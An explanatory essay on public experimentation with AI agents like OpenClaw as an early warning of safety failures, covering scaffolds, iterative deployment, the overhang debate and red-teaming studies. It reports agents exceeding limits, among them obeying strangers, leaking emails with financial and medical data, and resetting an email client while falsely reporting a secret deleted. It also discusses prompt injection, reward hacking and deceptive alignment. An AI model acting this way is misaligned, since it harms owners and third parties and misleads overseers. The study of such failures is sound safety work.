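# Public experimentation with AI agents as an early warning of safety failures

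## Scaffolds, outside developers and iterative deployment

In public experimentation with AI agents, people build and run agents outside the company that trained the underlying model, without that company's testing or supervision. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) uses "agent" to mean a system that runs on a language model and can plan and act toward a goal over several rounds. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the strongest models and sell access to them, but outside developers write much of the software that lets those models act. Anyone with a computer can install this software, connect it to an email account and a hard disk, and leave it running.

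Agents of this kind fail, sometimes in ways the model's developer had not tested. Some people think these failures are a useful early warning, because they happen while models are still weak enough that most mistakes do little harm, and developers can learn from them before releasing stronger systems. Others think developers learn little from most failures found this way. Which view is right depends on whether and how a mistake on someone's laptop leads to a safer model. That depends on how agents work and who controls each part of them.

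### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot send an email, and it retains nothing between calls. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it a loop, memory, tools and permissions, so that it can act as an agent. (*OpenClaw AI Agents*, from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, uses "scaffold" more narrowly, for the text files and conventions that give a model a lasting identity, memory and abilities.) An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it.

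OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold whose developers document its parts in unusual detail. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it in November 2025 as a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot, and within weeks more than 179,000 GitHub users had starred it.

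The centre of any scaffold is its loop. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes this as the run that turns one message into actions and a reply. Suppose an operator asks her agent over Telegram to find last month's electricity bill and forward it to her landlord. OpenClaw receives the message and assembles the context, all the text the model will get: a base prompt, descriptions of the available skills (add-on instructions for particular jobs), the operator's own instruction files and the conversation so far. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a file search for the word "electricity". OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's specification, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model may then request an email with an attachment. The cycle normally ends when the model returns a reply with no further tool request, and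 OpenClaw saves the transcript. The model itself only outputs requests, which the scaffold carries out with whatever rights the operator has given it. A run can be long, since each model attempt has a default time limit of 48 hours, a backup model gets a fresh 48 hours, and the operator can remove the limit.

An OpenClaw agent's memory is a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists one file for operating instructions, one for persona and tone, one for the user's preferences, a log for each day and an optional file of curated long-term memory. The scaffold loads the first three at the start of every session, so the agent appears to remember who it works for. In the version that Shapira and colleagues ran, the agent could edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. The instructions it follows may therefore differ from the ones its operator wrote,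 and anyone investigating why it did something has to find out which version was in force at the time.

Most chatbots act only when they receive a message, but OpenClaw also runs on a schedule. Originally, a "heartbeat" prompted the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist file. If nothing needed attention, the agent answered with a fixed code word and the operator saw nothing. In spring 2026 the interval was still 30 minutes, or one hour for operators who signed in with certain Anthropic credentials. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that an ordinary scheduled job, "Proactive check", has since replaced the heartbeat and still runs every 30 minutes by default. In principle, this lets an agent act all night with nobody at the keyboard, but Shapira and colleagues found less independence in practice. They ran six agents for two weeks in early 2026, and humans initiated most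 of what the agents did. Scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even after an upgrade fixed some of the problems, the agents did not use the schedule to pursue goals on their own unless someone explicitly told them to. The study covered only one set-up, with two models and an early version of the software, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling such agents autonomous.

OpenClaw connects the agent to other people through 15 or more messaging platforms, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and Discord. On most of them, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who sends a direct message gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats need the operator's prior approval. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and platforms.

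The most powerful tool is shell access, the ability to run commands on the computer's operating system. These commands can create, edit or delete files wherever the system permits, and OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that disabling the agent's separate file-editing tools does not make the shell read-only. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking a human and outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do). An operator can instead forbid commands altogether, allow only those on a list, require her approval for unlisted ones, or have a second model review unlisted ones and allow them, refuse them or refer them to her. OpenClaw's developers say they chose the permissive default deliberately for a personal assistant with one trusted operator, and that it is "not a vulnerability by itself".

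These settings are easy to confuse with written instructions, which are much weaker. The sample instruction file from OpenClaw contains the rule "Don't run destructive commands unless explicitly asked." This rule is only text in the model's context. The model will usually follow it but sometimes will not, and no part of the software checks. A list of permitted commands, by contrast, limits the agent regardless of what the model outputs. When an agent does damage, it matters a good deal whether the operator had set an enforceable limit or only written a request.

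### Who can see and change what

Three parties shape an agent like this, and each has a different view of it.

The model provider is the company that hosts the model and logs the calls an agent makes to it. OpenClaw's operators can choose among Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and others. The provider receives the context of every call, including the instruction files that the scaffold loads, the messages and the results of earlier tool use. It does not receive the settings that determine whether a command needs approval, or any effects that don't appear in tool results. Still, the provider has broad influence over agents. Shapira and colleagues list training, alignment procedures and system-level constraints, and a change to the model reaches every agent that runs on it. OpenClaw can also run a model on the operator's own machine, in which case there is no model provider in this sense and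 nobody outside sees the calls.

The scaffold author writes the loop, the tools, the base prompt and the defaults. OpenClaw's author sees almost nothing of how people use the software because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, all data stays on the user's machine, with no central server between the user and the agent. The author learns of a failure when someone reports it. A safer default takes effect on an existing agent only once the operator upgrades. When the heartbeat was replaced, for example, owners of existing agents had to install the new version and run a repair command. A public registry held at least 5,705 community-written skills by early 2026, so the instructions and code behind one agent may come from several people who don't know each other.

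The operator can see one agent's transcripts, configuration and files, and usually the consequences of its actions. She can change the model, the instructions and the permissions, or switch the agent off. Shapira and colleagues call this person the owner and distinguish her from non-owners, who can write to the agent but have no administrative authority over it. But OpenClaw's developers warn that if several people can message one agent with tools, each of them can steer the same set of permissions. They also describe the software as "both a product and an experiment", and advise operators to begin with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. Only the operator decides when that confidence is justified. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers deliberately started with broad access instead, giving agents on isolated virtual machines unrestricted shell access, in some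 cases with administrator rights.

The provider therefore sees a small part of what each of very many agents does, the operator sees everything one agent does, and the scaffold author has the code but almost no record of how people use it.

### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems and using what is learned from their real-world use to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states the doctrine most clearly. The company once thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single moment at which AI would jump from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to treat current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to withhold GPT-2 at first. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually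 more useful systems. In this "continuous world", it says, the way to make the next system safe and useful is "to learn from the current system". OpenAI says that release improves its understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits into people's hands. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI called lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, "useful but not definitive" for later models. It foresaw models whose risks would outweigh their benefits, and proposed testing them in secure settings, releasing them only to trusted users, or releasing their outputs instead of the models themselves. It also anticipated agents that run on personal devices, outside any central infrastructure, and said people must still be able to intervene and shut down their capabilities, through means such as remote monitoring,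 secure containment and fail-safes.

In iterative deployment, a company releases a system, watches how people use it, and then builds the next one. Public experimentation divides those jobs among people who don't know each other. An outside developer writes the scaffold, an operator sets the permissions, and the company that will train the next model sees at most the model calls. Whether learning from deployment still works under this arrangement is disputed.

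### The claim as a chain of conditions

Supporters of public experimentation argue that outsiders who give weak models loops, tools and wide permissions will run into failures before stronger models arrive, and that developers can use those failures to make the stronger models safer. Some add that it keeps the agent overhang small, meaning the gap between what existing models could do with good scaffolds and what they can do with current ones. A single failure helps make stronger models safer only if six things go right. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent with shell access to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder of family photographs.

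1. The failure occurs while the stakes are low. The loss of the photographs hurts one household. The same mistake on a hospital's server would be a harm in its own right, whatever anyone learned from it. Permissions set the stakes here as much as the model's ability does.
2. Somebody notices. The operator may not open that folder for months.
3. A record survives. The transcript sits on the operator's own disk, so she has to keep it, and either it or an accurate account of it has to reach someone who can use it.
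4. Someone traces the failure to a cause. The model may have misread a file path, the scaffold may have passed on an incomplete listing, the settings may have allowed deletion without approval, or the request may have been too vague. If the damage fell on strangers, they first have to find out who ran the agent.
5. The finding leads to a repair. Only the provider can retrain the model, only the author can change the default for everyone, and only the operator can tighten the settings on her own machine, so the finding has to reach the right one of them.
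6. The lesson is true of stronger models. If the cause was a misread path, a better model may simply stop making the mistake. If the model treated a loose request as licence to delete anything large, a better model could do the same thing more thoroughly.

A failure must meet all six conditions to yield a usable lesson, so the expected number of lessons from *N* failures is *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆, where each *p* is the chance that a failure meets one condition, given that it has met the ones before. If every chance is 80%, about 26% of failures yield a lesson. If every chance is 50%, under 2% do, although 1,000 failures would still yield about 16 lessons. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A large number of experimenters can therefore make up for losing most failures along the way. More experimenters do not help if the most important failures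 always drop out at the same point, for example because no operator is in a position to notice them.

Opponents of the claim expect that without a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, monitors the results and can stop, failures will go unmonitored, be hard to trace and provide little information about the next model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, supplies much of the reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, although he is criticizing OpenAI's own doctrine there and supports iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions. He holds that it works only if one uses it "in part to figure out when to stop". He thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed iterative deployment than with open, because closed deployment leaves better options if something goes wrong. He also doubts that progress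 is as continuous as OpenAI assumes. He worries about the points at which safety methods stop working or new capabilities make their failure far more dangerous, and he expects the two to arrive together, since one is a key cause of the other. If he is right, a long record of minor failures in weak agents could leave people confident just before that record stops applying.

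## The argument for experimenting while models are weak

The case for public experimentation took shape in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. A game designer, Toran Bruce Richards, published AutoGPT, a scaffold that used the model to list tasks, put them in order and carry them out with plug-ins for web browsing and other tools. It reached the top of GitHub's rankings but accomplished almost nothing. In *On AutoGPT* (2023), Mowshowitz thought it was good that people were experimenting with agents then and not later. He was concerned about both modest dangers, such as malware, and the possibility that AI might one day kill everyone.

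A few months later, Paul Christiano (2023) reached a more guarded conclusion through a different argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano is an alignment researcher who had helped start ARC Evals, a team that tests whether models are becoming able to cause catastrophes. He wanted the team to publish more about the tasks it set, how particular agents did on them, and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. One objection was that this information helps people build better agents. He answered that getting better agents sooner is less harmful than it seems. He was not defending hobbyists who give an agent their passwords, but his answer applies to public experimentation too.

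### Overhang and dry tinder

Mowshowitz would have preferred models that never act. Such a model could be far better than any human at most tasks, and someone could ask it how to build safe fusion plants and get its best answer without the model trying to bring anything about. But this plan fails as soon as somebody writes code that turns the model into an agent, and people were already doing that in spring 2023. One of them had made ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT instructed to sow distrust and destroy humanity. Mowshowitz added that a well-meant goal such as ending world hunger could be just as dangerous in a strong enough agent, because the goal doesn't specify how to achieve it.

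He reasoned that if agents are coming regardless, it is better to build them from today's models. People would then meet slightly more capable agents each year, with warnings and chances to correct mistakes. Otherwise, the agent overhang would grow until someone wrote a good scaffold and very capable agents appeared all at once.

Christiano gives the best evidence that people would have built agents anyway. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. AutoGPT and similar tools also had several independent inventors, and they became popular before they worked.

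The writer Sarah Constantin doubted that tinkering with agents like AutoGPT would lead to dangerous ones. She thought a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world, and goals that stay fixed when its way of describing the world changes. She expected neither in the 2020s, and probably neither in the 2030s. If she is right, AutoGPT's failures are a warning about something other than dangerous agents. Mowshowitz replied in *On AutoGPT* that years of tinkering by the whole internet would probably produce goals about as stable as a human's, and that people would keep trying because working agents would make so much money.

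Christiano called the overhang "dry tinder". Companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on scaffolds, and scaffolds mattered a lot to what the whole system could do, cheap improvements would go unused until incentives rose and people found them all in a rush. Working on scaffolds early uses up some of those improvements, which slows progress later. He thought the same was true to some extent of most AI investment in 2023. A company that buys every available chip gets an immediate boost, but the next boost has to wait for the manufacturer to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

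Nobody knew how large the overhang was. *AI #23*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that no agent could do more than 15% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built around four mock websites. A score like that could come from a weak model or from a poor scaffold. Mowshowitz expected tinkering to quickly show which tasks were hard for the model itself and which only needed better software around it. If he was right, public experiments measure the overhang as well as reduce it.

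### What a day of acceleration costs

Christiano put numbers on the trade, and they fit a simple formula. Suppose that work on scaffolds speeds up AI progress by one day now. Because it uses up improvements that people would otherwise have found later, it gives back *c* days later. A later day may be worth more for safety than a present one, so let *v* be the worth of a later day, measured in present days. The trade costs one present day and returns *c* days worth *v* each:

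net = *cv* − 1

He guessed that *c* is 0.5 and *v* is about 2, so the trade breaks even (0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0). He was open to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* at 2, *c* = 0 loses the whole day (−1) and *c* = 0.9 gains most of a day (+0.8). In general, the trade breaks even when *c* = 1/*v*. The table gives the net in present days.

| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
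| *c* = 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| *c* = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| *c* = 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Every entry in the first column is negative, so someone who thinks a day in 2023 was worth as much as any later day should reject the trade at every value of *c* that Christiano considered. He had two reasons for a higher *v*. He expected technical work on risk to grow enormously once systems became risky, because researchers could then study failures in systems close to the ones that matter. He also thought governments respond mainly to what AI can do. For policy, he rated one day in 2023 as far better than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. The policy argument would be weaker if most useful policy research came from altruists who would work on AI at any level of danger, but he found that implausible because the amount and quality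 of research had already risen with capabilities.

The value of *c* is more doubtful. Christiano pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Areas with little investment have a *c* above zero, because they can expand easily later. He put software above zero and computer chips well below it. A reader of the post suggested another reason for a lower *c*, which is that people who practise building agents now will be better at it when strong models arrive. Christiano had heard the more general claim that early progress builds momentum and speeds up later progress, but he thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite. Mowshowitz called the effect modest in *AI #23*. He argued that if buyers use up the supply of chips faster, manufacturers will build more and build them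 sooner, since "none of this is on a fixed schedule". If early progress does speed up later progress, *c* is negative and a higher *v* makes the net worse. For example, a *c* of −0.2 and a *v* of 2 give a net of −1.4.

By Christiano's own reasoning, the trade should have become worse since 2023, when his estimates of *c* and *v* made it only break even. His estimate of *c* depended on agents being an underfunded area, which they no longer are. His estimate of *v* depended on the important days being well ahead, and some of them have presumably arrived. Both values should therefore be lower now. A supporter of public experimentation in 2026 needs either different estimates of *c* and *v* or a different benefit.

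These figures are guesses, which Christiano introduced with phrases such as "If I had to guess". He also thought that better agents would draw more money into AI generally, which the formula leaves out. He tentatively guessed that improving agents was good for safety overall, but he "would strongly discourage anyone" from speeding them up for that purpose, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. A reader pointed out that the argument also assumes the next jump in capability is not itself the disaster, because a disaster at that point would leave no later days to get back.

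Another benefit could be what people learn. Christiano deliberately leaves this out of his calculation, to show that he would be ambivalent even if agents had no bearing on safety. Let *b* be the value, in present days, of the safety lessons from each day of acceleration. The net becomes *cv* − 1 + *b*. At his central guesses this equals *b*, so the argument depends entirely on whether failures lead to usable lessons. At *c* = 0.25 and *v* = 2, the lessons from each day of acceleration would have to be worth at least half a day to break even. Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and his "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the acceleration does harm. But he had in mind careful evaluations by a specialist team, and an operator who never looks at her transcripts produces much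 less understanding.

### Whether people would have tried it anyway

Public experimentation includes both using existing scaffolds and publishing better ones, but the costs in the formula come mostly from people who publish better ones. An operator who uses an existing scaffold to sort her email accelerates very little.

Another commenter on Christiano's post suggested separating harmless experiments from harmful ones by asking whether people would soon have tried the same thing anyway. If someone is about to build ChaosGPT, then carefully imitating it in a controlled environment, a little at a time and before the model's release, is better than what would otherwise happen. This holds even if Christiano is wrong about overhang and scaffolds. Building a better ChaosGPT than users would have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody knows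 in advance what people will try, so some cases are unclear. The test can also fail when companies watch one another, since each could build something dangerous because it expects the others to. This problem did not apply to ChaosGPT, because somebody was going to make it whatever the large companies did.

The test gives a fairly clear answer for ordinary operators. They would have tried it anyway, so discouraging any one of them changes little, and the useful question is how to learn from what they do. The test is harder for researchers and developers of new scaffolds to meet. A researcher who gives an agent administrator rights on an isolated machine, as Shapira and colleagues did, can say that thousands of operators already grant broad access at home. Someone who invents a much more capable scaffold cannot say this, though Christiano's history of repeated invention helps her a little,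 since it suggests that somebody else would have had the idea within months.

The same history weakens the claim that experimenters deserve credit for reducing the overhang. If the improvements were coming anyway, one more experimenter does little to make danger arrive sooner or to reduce a later jump, though she may still be the one who notices a safety failure.

### Small first disasters

In the 2023 online discussion of AutoGPT, one participant made a more dramatic version of the argument, imagining a later AutoGPT that breaks into a cluster of supercomputers, or tricks IT staff by email, in pursuit of some ordinary goal. The agent might even obtain more keys to OpenAI's service and start copies of itself. But all of its thinking would still go through OpenAI, which could stop it by refusing its calls. To do worse, the agent would have to defeat OpenAI in particular. The episode might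 frighten governments into a treaty on larger models without killing anyone. The participant was not hoping for a disaster, but suggested that the first one from this kind of agent would probably be survivable, while the first from other kinds of AI might not be.

The participant also acknowledged that the argument doesn't cover agents running on openly available models. No provider can shut these agents off, and by the time one did anything alarming, it could be copying itself from machine to machine. OpenClaw can run on such models, so only some public experiments have the protection that the argument relies on. Even for hosted models, the provider has to notice which calls come from the agent causing the trouble.

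Christiano made a related point in a footnote. If agents brought new risks as large as the ones researchers already worried about, or larger, he would be even keener to explore them early. He would also be even more sceptical of buying time for the alignment research of the day, since it would have been studying the wrong problem. This is a good reason to look for unknown kinds of failure before models are strong, but it assumes that the new risks appear in weak agents. For example, a danger that appears only when an agent can plan over weeks will not show up in one that loses track of its task after an hour.

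An early warning also has to lead someone to act. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit in advance to a sign that would worry them. He considered software entrepreneur Amjad Masad's proposal that the real test for an agent is whether it can make money. An agent that could earn more than it costs to run, with no low limit on its profit, might be able to reinvest its gains and gather resources and power. Mowshowitz thought the details mattered, such as how much direction the agent needed at first and whether its method would keep working. He also suggested putting agents into online games with a goal like collecting as much gold as possible, to see whether they would try to take over the game world. He warned that an agent able to do that by persuading human players might also act outside the game.

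The strongest objection to his argument comes from his own forecasts. He predicted that evaluators would find behaviour in GPT-5-level models that everyone had earlier called a reason not to release, and that the companies would then announce safeguards, change the standard and release anyway. He also expected people to be "in denial about the implications" when agents escaped control. Someone who believes this should not expect much from warnings. His forecasts and his argument are compatible only if some warnings are strong enough to overcome denial, or if warnings are mainly useful to the engineers who fix problems rather than the people who decide on releases. Small failures influence engineers more easily than governments, so the argument that warnings help engineers looks stronger than the argument that they could lead to a treaty.

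### Weaker models, and the turn to reinforcement learning

Christiano also thought that scaffolds make AI safer directly. A better scaffold lets a weaker model reach the same level of ability, which matters because he thought the main danger came from training large models on results alone, with nobody able to follow what goes on inside. In the worst case, deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training only because that serves aims of its own. He argued that this is less likely when the model is simpler and the system relies more on connections that humans designed. A scaffold that divides a job into steps, each described in ordinary language, also lets people see what the system is doing and intervene partway through.

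His example was AutoGPT, which pursues a goal by choosing steps that a person would rate highly, given what the goal means. Even 2023 models would avoid steps that people found unacceptable, and AutoGPT's builder is under no pressure to state the goal as a number. He therefore thought agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

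Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under the post. He still favoured sharing information about capabilities, but he knew of almost no task on which splitting the work among sub-processes beat a good prompt. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end training, in which developers train a model on whole tasks in complicated environments and let it find its own way of doing them. Such an agent would do more of its planning internally, where it would be hard to audit, and Habryka thought this among the worst ways for AI to develop. Another commenter answered his point about sub-processes with Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its creators had removed parts of its scaffold one at a time and found that it performed worse without them. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would solve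 the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding.

Christiano replied with testable predictions. He expected a growing gap between a model's immediate answers and what it can do with chains of thought, tools and divided tasks. He put a 50% chance on division helping about as much as chain of thought does when each part of the system sees only its own piece of the task. He expected models trained end to end to keep using steps that people could follow, at least superficially. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to performance.

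Habryka was right about the training. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model takes an action, a reward function scores how well it met the goal, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely (Patel and Kourabi, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that companies mostly scaled up training on internet text until 2023, and in 2024 began to scale up reinforcement learning that teaches models to produce chains of thought. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that major gains are coming from more computing power for reinforcement learning. The general direction is not in much doubt, but the claim about the shared base model needs some caution, because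 Kourabi and Patel are industry analysts confirming their own earlier thesis and OpenAI has not published a full account of its training.

Christiano was right that the gap between quick answers and longer reasoning would matter increasingly, since the new training largely teaches models to reason at length. Agents also still use human tools, such as the shell and email. But a scaffold like OpenClaw lets the model decide what to do next instead of dividing the job into small parts designed by people. The planning happens in the model, as Habryka expected, though Christiano argued that planning outside the model would be safer. The scaffold still records each action, and an operator can still block one.

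*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3, expresses concern about the use of reinforcement learning to raise capability. The earlier hope had been that companies would keep to models trained on language, with some further training to make them helpful. Christiano had not ruled out reinforcement learning. In his replies he favoured rewarding a model when an overseer approves of a proposed action, regardless of its results, and he foresaw that competition might force developers to reward results as well.

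Christiano's forecast about reward hacking assumed that nobody needed to give agents measurable goals. That assumption no longer holds, because agents are trained with reward functions, which are measurable goals, and training makes any loophole in them more attractive. By June 2025 the problem was prominent enough for Patel and Kourabi to put it in their subtitle, while agents were still well short of human-level usefulness in most work. A subtitle is weak evidence of how serious the problem had become, and "serious" is open to interpretation, but reward hacking seems to have become serious before agents became that useful, the reverse of the order Christiano hoped for. In 2023, one reader had warned him that agents might learn to fool an overseer model even without numerical goals.

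If Kourabi and Patel are right about the shared base model, the overhang was real, since the same base model could do far more after further training. But only OpenAI could do that training. Public experimenters can use up the improvements that depend on loops, tools and prompts, but not those that depend on training, which by this account included some of the largest. So even after a great deal of public experimentation, agents' abilities could still jump suddenly when a company releases its next model.

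### Mowshowitz's forecasts

*On AutoGPT* ended with a long list of predictions that it expected to look silly within weeks. The short-term ones did well. It predicted that agents would remain severely limited for a while, that they would be useful mainly for bounded jobs with familiar steps, and that "overhyped" would be a fair word. In the summer of 2023, Christiano and Habryka, who disagreed about much else, both assumed that AutoGPT did not really work yet.

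He also predicted growing economic pressure to give agents more authority and to take them "off the leash". OpenClaw's permissive defaults for shell commands support this prediction. He warned that anyone who let an agent read email or roam the internet would probably regret it because of prompt injection, and that warning still holds.

His boldest prediction was that by the end of 2023 people would have set agents loose on the internet with no means of controlling them or shutting them down. Nothing in the public record of that year fits this description, and even in early 2026 the agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly waited for a human to prompt them. But it could now happen, because when an agent runs unattended on its operator's own hardware and model, only the operator can switch it off.

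## How large numbers of users find failures that testers miss

A developer's own testers run an agent a limited number of times, on tasks they thought of themselves. Outside users run it many more times, and they bring jobs, files and habits that no tester planned for. For many failures, this variety matters more than the number of runs.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose an agent goes wrong in a particular way with probability *p* on each run. One run avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, *n* runs all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

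1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose that once in every 10,000 runs, on average, an agent deletes a folder its user wanted to keep. A team that makes 100 test runs has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. After 30,000 runs, the chance is about 95%. A small team would need a long time to do that many runs, but 1,000 operators who each give their agent one job a day would do them in a month.

If a rare failure occurs at rate *p*, about 3/*p* runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conversely, a tester who sees no failure in *n* runs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be 3%, 300 times the rate in the example.

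The same arithmetic can also be used to estimate the harm to users, since members of the public who find a failure are often the ones harmed by it. Over 30,000 runs, the agent deletes three users' folders on average. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to estimate this kind of risk. If an agent does something unsafe in 5% of its tasks, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in 50 tasks is over 92%, and an agent that is always on can get through 50 tasks in a day or two.

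The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If operators notice one in ten, they need ten times as many runs.

### When users copy each other

The weakest assumption here is that the runs are independent. OpenClaw's operators start from the same default settings and base prompt. They choose from a fairly short list of models, can install skills from the same public registry, and probably ask for many of the same things. Their 30,000 runs may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

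A slightly richer model shows how much this matters. Call one combination of model, settings, files and task a situation. Suppose the failure can occur only in a share *q* of situations, and that in those it occurs on a fraction *r* of runs, so that the average rate is *p* = *qr*. Operators cover *m* situations between them and make *k* runs in each. A given situation reveals the failure with probability *q*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ], and the chance that at least one of them does is

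1 − (1 − *q*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ])ᵐ

If one situation in 1,000 is vulnerable, and the failure occurs in one of every ten runs there, the average rate is still 1 in 10,000. The table shows what 30,000 runs would reveal in that case.

| Different situations | Runs in each | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 86% |
| 300 | 100 | 26% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, everyone has copied the same situation, and the crowd is less likely to find the failure than a small team. A hundred test runs, each in a different situation, have a 1% chance of finding it, ten times the chance of 30,000 identical runs.

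Repetition helps when a failure depends on luck instead of circumstances. If every situation carried the same 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, repeating one situation 30,000 times would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. Real failures seem to depend on both luck and circumstances. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents with the same model and owner to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. The agents had separate conversation histories, though, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

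How many failures OpenClaw's users find will depend more on the variety of situations they create than on the number of users, and that variety is hard to estimate from outside.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* shows what a small but varied group can find. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on two servers of the chat service Discord. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own storage, and the agents used email accounts. The researchers first told the agents to introduce themselves by email to members of the lab, giving them only the members' names. Then they invited colleagues to break the agents in any way they could think of. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks.

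The researchers published eleven case studies, many of which involved agents obeying the wrong person. The agents Doug and Mira ran shell commands for people who had no authority over them. Another agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but sent the whole email when asked, including the number, a bank account number and medical details (the researchers had invented the person). Ash accepted a researcher who was using its owner's display name, and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. It also stored a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. When the outsider added harmful rules, Ash followed them, removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. In a case from after the two-week study, Ash emailed its contacts a false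 accusation against a named person because someone posing as its owner asked it to.

In other cases the agents did much more than the request needed. A researcher asked Ash to delete one email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its entire email client, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Ash had also published six researchers' names without asking. One of them complained and kept rejecting Ash's remedies until it had removed names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Two agents instructed to answer each other kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). Ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed an owner's mail server, and the agent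 did not warn the owner.

In one of the remaining two cases, Quinn's replies on subjects such as Hong Kong politics broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the model's provider. In the ninth case, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, which was mostly a success.

The researchers also describe five attempts that failed. Agents refused to pass a malicious announcement on to other agents, to forge the sender of an email, and to alter stored emails directly. Doug and Mira rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their check was unreliable because they asked one of the accounts that the impostor would have controlled. The fifth attempt was the file request that Mira granted and Doug refused. Doug then warned Mira that the researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious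 policy.

Shapira and colleagues set out only to prove that a failure can happen, and one example is enough for that. They say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, and readers cannot calculate rates from the study because the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The cases are far from independent, since seven of the eleven involve Ash, whose memory carried over from one researcher's visit to the next. They also do not show which of the two models is safer, because the researchers did not run the same tests on both.

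Shapira and colleagues add another limit in a later web version: their "homebrewed" system departed from OpenClaw's default settings and from its advice against letting several people use one agent. The cases where strangers gave orders are therefore evidence about agents that strangers can reach, and are less of a concern for an operator who keeps the defaults and is the only person talking to her agent.

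The way the researchers found the failures supports the arithmetic on variety. Several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed, until one tried in a new private conversation, where Ash had no record of the earlier suspicious requests. More attempts in the old conversation would probably have kept failing. The email reset happened during an experiment on whether an agent would keep a secret, and the researchers probably wouldn't have thought to test for it. One failure needed no adversary. The owners' instruction to check email and respond "when appropriate" led an agent to answer the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had told it when to stop. Fixing this took several days of rewording. Ordinary operators are likely to run into this kind of failure often, but a tester focused on attacking the agent may miss it.

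### Thirty-four fixed cases

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, tested the same software on a fixed list of 34 cases. They ran OpenClaw on one model, MiniMax M2.1, with the same tools throughout. The agent worked on a real computer without a sandbox, in a limited workspace. Twenty cases came from two existing collections of safety tests, ATBench and LPS-Bench, and seven came from a study of agents that deceive their users. The team wrote the other seven for OpenClaw. Where a task needed an account such as Gmail, the agent wrote the intended action to a file instead of carrying it out.

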